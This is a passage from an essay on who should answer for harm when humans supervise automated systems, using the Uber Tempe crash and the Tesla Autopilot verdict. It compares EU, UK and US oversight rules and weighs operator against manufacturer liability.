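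The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds when she first drove past the crash site. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking. This is probably a little too low. The investigators seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at full speed. Correcting for this gives the operator about 2.7 to 4.3 seconds. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers who were already watching the road took over in an estimated 1.6 seconds, so an attentive operator would have had a good chance of stopping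 in time.

Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which removed someone who could have noticed the pedestrian or told the operator to put the phone away. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it knew about the problem. It had no safety division. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which gave operators good reason to expect another uneventful trip.

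Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car's own braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, assuming the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

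### Who was prosecuted

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Her lawyers argued that she had been checking work messages and only listening to the show. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one else faced charges.

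The prosecution of Vasquez supports much of what Elish predicted. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator could be charged. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although she had no say in the braking design, the disabling of the Volvo system or the decision to have one person in the car.

But Vasquez had more control than Elish's account suggests. She had a clear view, a working brake pedal and probably enough time, and she broke a rule whose purpose she must have understood. The company faced consequences too. Arizona suspended its permission to test, and the company closed its Tempe operation. Vasquez deserved blame, but she was the only one criminally punished, although others had helped to create the danger. Elish's idea is more convincing as a claim about that imbalance than as a claim that operators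 are innocent.

The Uber crash gives little support to Matthias's argument that no one can fairly be held responsible when a learning machine acts in ways its makers and operators could not predict. Engineers at Uber chose when the car could brake, and the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. People could have foreseen this failure, and too many parties could be blamed for it, rather than none.

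The definition of meaningful human control fits the case better. The car could not respond reliably to an obvious reason to slow down, so it met the tracking condition only while an operator was watching. Much like the programmers and commanders in the earlier example, Uber's engineers knew the software was unfinished and relied on operators to correct its mistakes, while the operators could come to trust it after thousands of uneventful trips. The tracing condition is harder to judge, because Uber had trained Vasquez on the system's limits.

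### The verdict against Tesla

A jury divided the blame differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

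Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

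| | Tempe, 2018 | Key Largo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Paid test operator | Owner of the car |
| Distraction | Phone streaming a television show | Dropped phone |
| Result for that person | Criminal conviction and probation | 67% of the fault, after an earlier settlement |
| Result for the company | No charges and a private settlement | 33% of the fault and about $243 million to pay |

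The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla is liable for a third of that, about $43 million, and for another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter similar conduct. The percentages of fault are therefore a poor guide to how much each side pays. They also don't measure how far McGee or the software determined the outcome, because they are a judgment of fault.

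In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee admitted that he had been distracted, which suggests that the fault of the nearest person does not always shield the manufacturer. But the two cases went through different kinds of court. A civil jury can split fault between a driver and a company, while a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a crime. It is usually easier to prove that someone looked at a phone than that a company's staffing decisions amounted to a crime. These legal differences may explain the different outcomes better than any change in attitudes between 2018 and 2025.

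### What the law asks of human oversight

Operators can intervene effectively only if they have authority, competence, awareness of the situation and time, according to Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*. European, British and American rules cover these requirements unevenly.

| | Enough time | Competence | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
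| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not mentioned | Training and support required | Override and stop functions required |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Required before a takeover | Driving licence required | User can take control |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | No minimum | Training required | Required, but not approval of each attack |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

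Neither article specifies how much time the person must have. A company could supply a stop button and a trained, authorised operator but still set a 20-second limit, which was too short for most proposals in the earlier queueing example. The text doesn't settle whether such oversight is effective, though a court might decide that it isn't. Gaube and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe.

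In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) observe that people can take 10 minutes to notice a critical situation, understand it and act correctly. They prefer the concept of meaningful human control to the Act's idea of oversight because it also covers staffing, workload and how an organisation learns from accidents.

The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. For cars, trains and drones, the Act mostly leaves the details to those industries' own rules, which must take Article 14 into account.

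The UK Automated Vehicles Act gives the clearest rule on how much time a person must have to take over from an automated system. It calls a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. If the system issues a request to take over, it must give the person enough time to prepare, keep driving in the meantime and cope safely if they don't respond. The Act doesn't set this time in seconds. A user who ignores the request can become liable once the time runs out.

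A licensed company is responsible for overseeing each journey by a vehicle with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi. That approach would direct attention to the employer after a mistake like the one in Austin, where a remote agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus.

The protection applies only to self-driving cars, and a car does not count as self-driving if someone has to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately. Vasquez and McGee both had to do that, so the Act would not have protected either of them. The government plans to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

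The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Operators must have training, a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its users intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions.

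The directive sets no minimum time for an operator's decision. It also exempts some supervised defensive weapons, including those that protect staffed bases against time-critical attacks, from an extra review by senior officials. Patriot's automatic mode does a similar job, and the crews in 2003 had seconds to decide. In a review, officials might have asked whether the crews had the training and information to use that time, though they could not have given them more of it.

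A commander can exercise judgment before an attack by choosing where and when a weapon may operate. Some scholars consider that sufficient, while others insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the first group that control need not come at the last moment, but they doubt that commanders can properly assess all they would need to know about the weapon, the enemy and nearby civilians. The directive is also only internal policy, which a future defence secretary can change, and it gives victims no right to compensation.

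### Who should answer for the harm

The main practical argument for holding operators responsible is that it may keep them alert. The operator is often the last person who can prevent harm, and the risk of prosecution is a strong reason to put their phone away. Victims and their families may also want a person to explain what happened and answer for it, and an insurance payment doesn't give them that.

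Punishment can only deter what people choose to do. It may stop an operator from watching television, but it can't make them recognise an unfamiliar fault in two seconds or stay alert through months in which nothing goes wrong. Even for deliberate misconduct, the threat has to be believable. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught using phones, but it checked so rarely that operators had little reason to expect to be caught. After the crash, it installed cameras that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Such a system probably does more to keep operators alert than the remote prospect of a trial.

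Fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting mistakes, so aviation tries to limit that fear. EU aviation law defines a "just culture", in which front-line staff aren't punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training. Johnsen and Park note that it does not protect gross negligence or wilful violations. Watching a show while supervising a test car would probably fall into one of those categories, while misunderstanding a confusing set of alarms usually would not.

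The case for shifting liability to makers and employers is that they set the staffing, the time limits and the design, and can usually afford to compensate victims. If a safeguard would prevent $3 million of harm a year, a company that expects to pay full damages has a financial reason to spend up to $3 million a year on it, but only up to $1 million if it expects to pay a third of them.

A new EU directive on product liability moves in this direction. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. If both a defect and an inattentive operator caused the harm, the operator's share of the fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla had to pay only its one-third share of the plaintiffs' losses.

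If companies are liable, they may withdraw systems that would have saved lives, or treat damages as an ordinary business expense. A manufacturer also can't fully control an operator who ignores clear instructions, and making the manufacturer pay for every resulting accident would raise prices for careful users.

The people who pay compensation don't have to be the people who are punished. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person doesn't have to wait for a driver and a software company to settle who was responsible. Punishment can then depend on what each person chose to do with the time and information they had. After the Überlingen collision, a bereaved father blamed the air traffic controller who had been on duty and killed him. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of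 the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. Three of them were managers, and all four had shaped the conditions the controller worked in.

Judging operators fairly requires evidence of the conditions they worked under. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. A log that records only the AI's alert and the operator's response can make a ten-second delay look like carelessness. If the log also records six other waiting alerts and when each appeared on the screen, a court can judge whether anyone could have responded in time.
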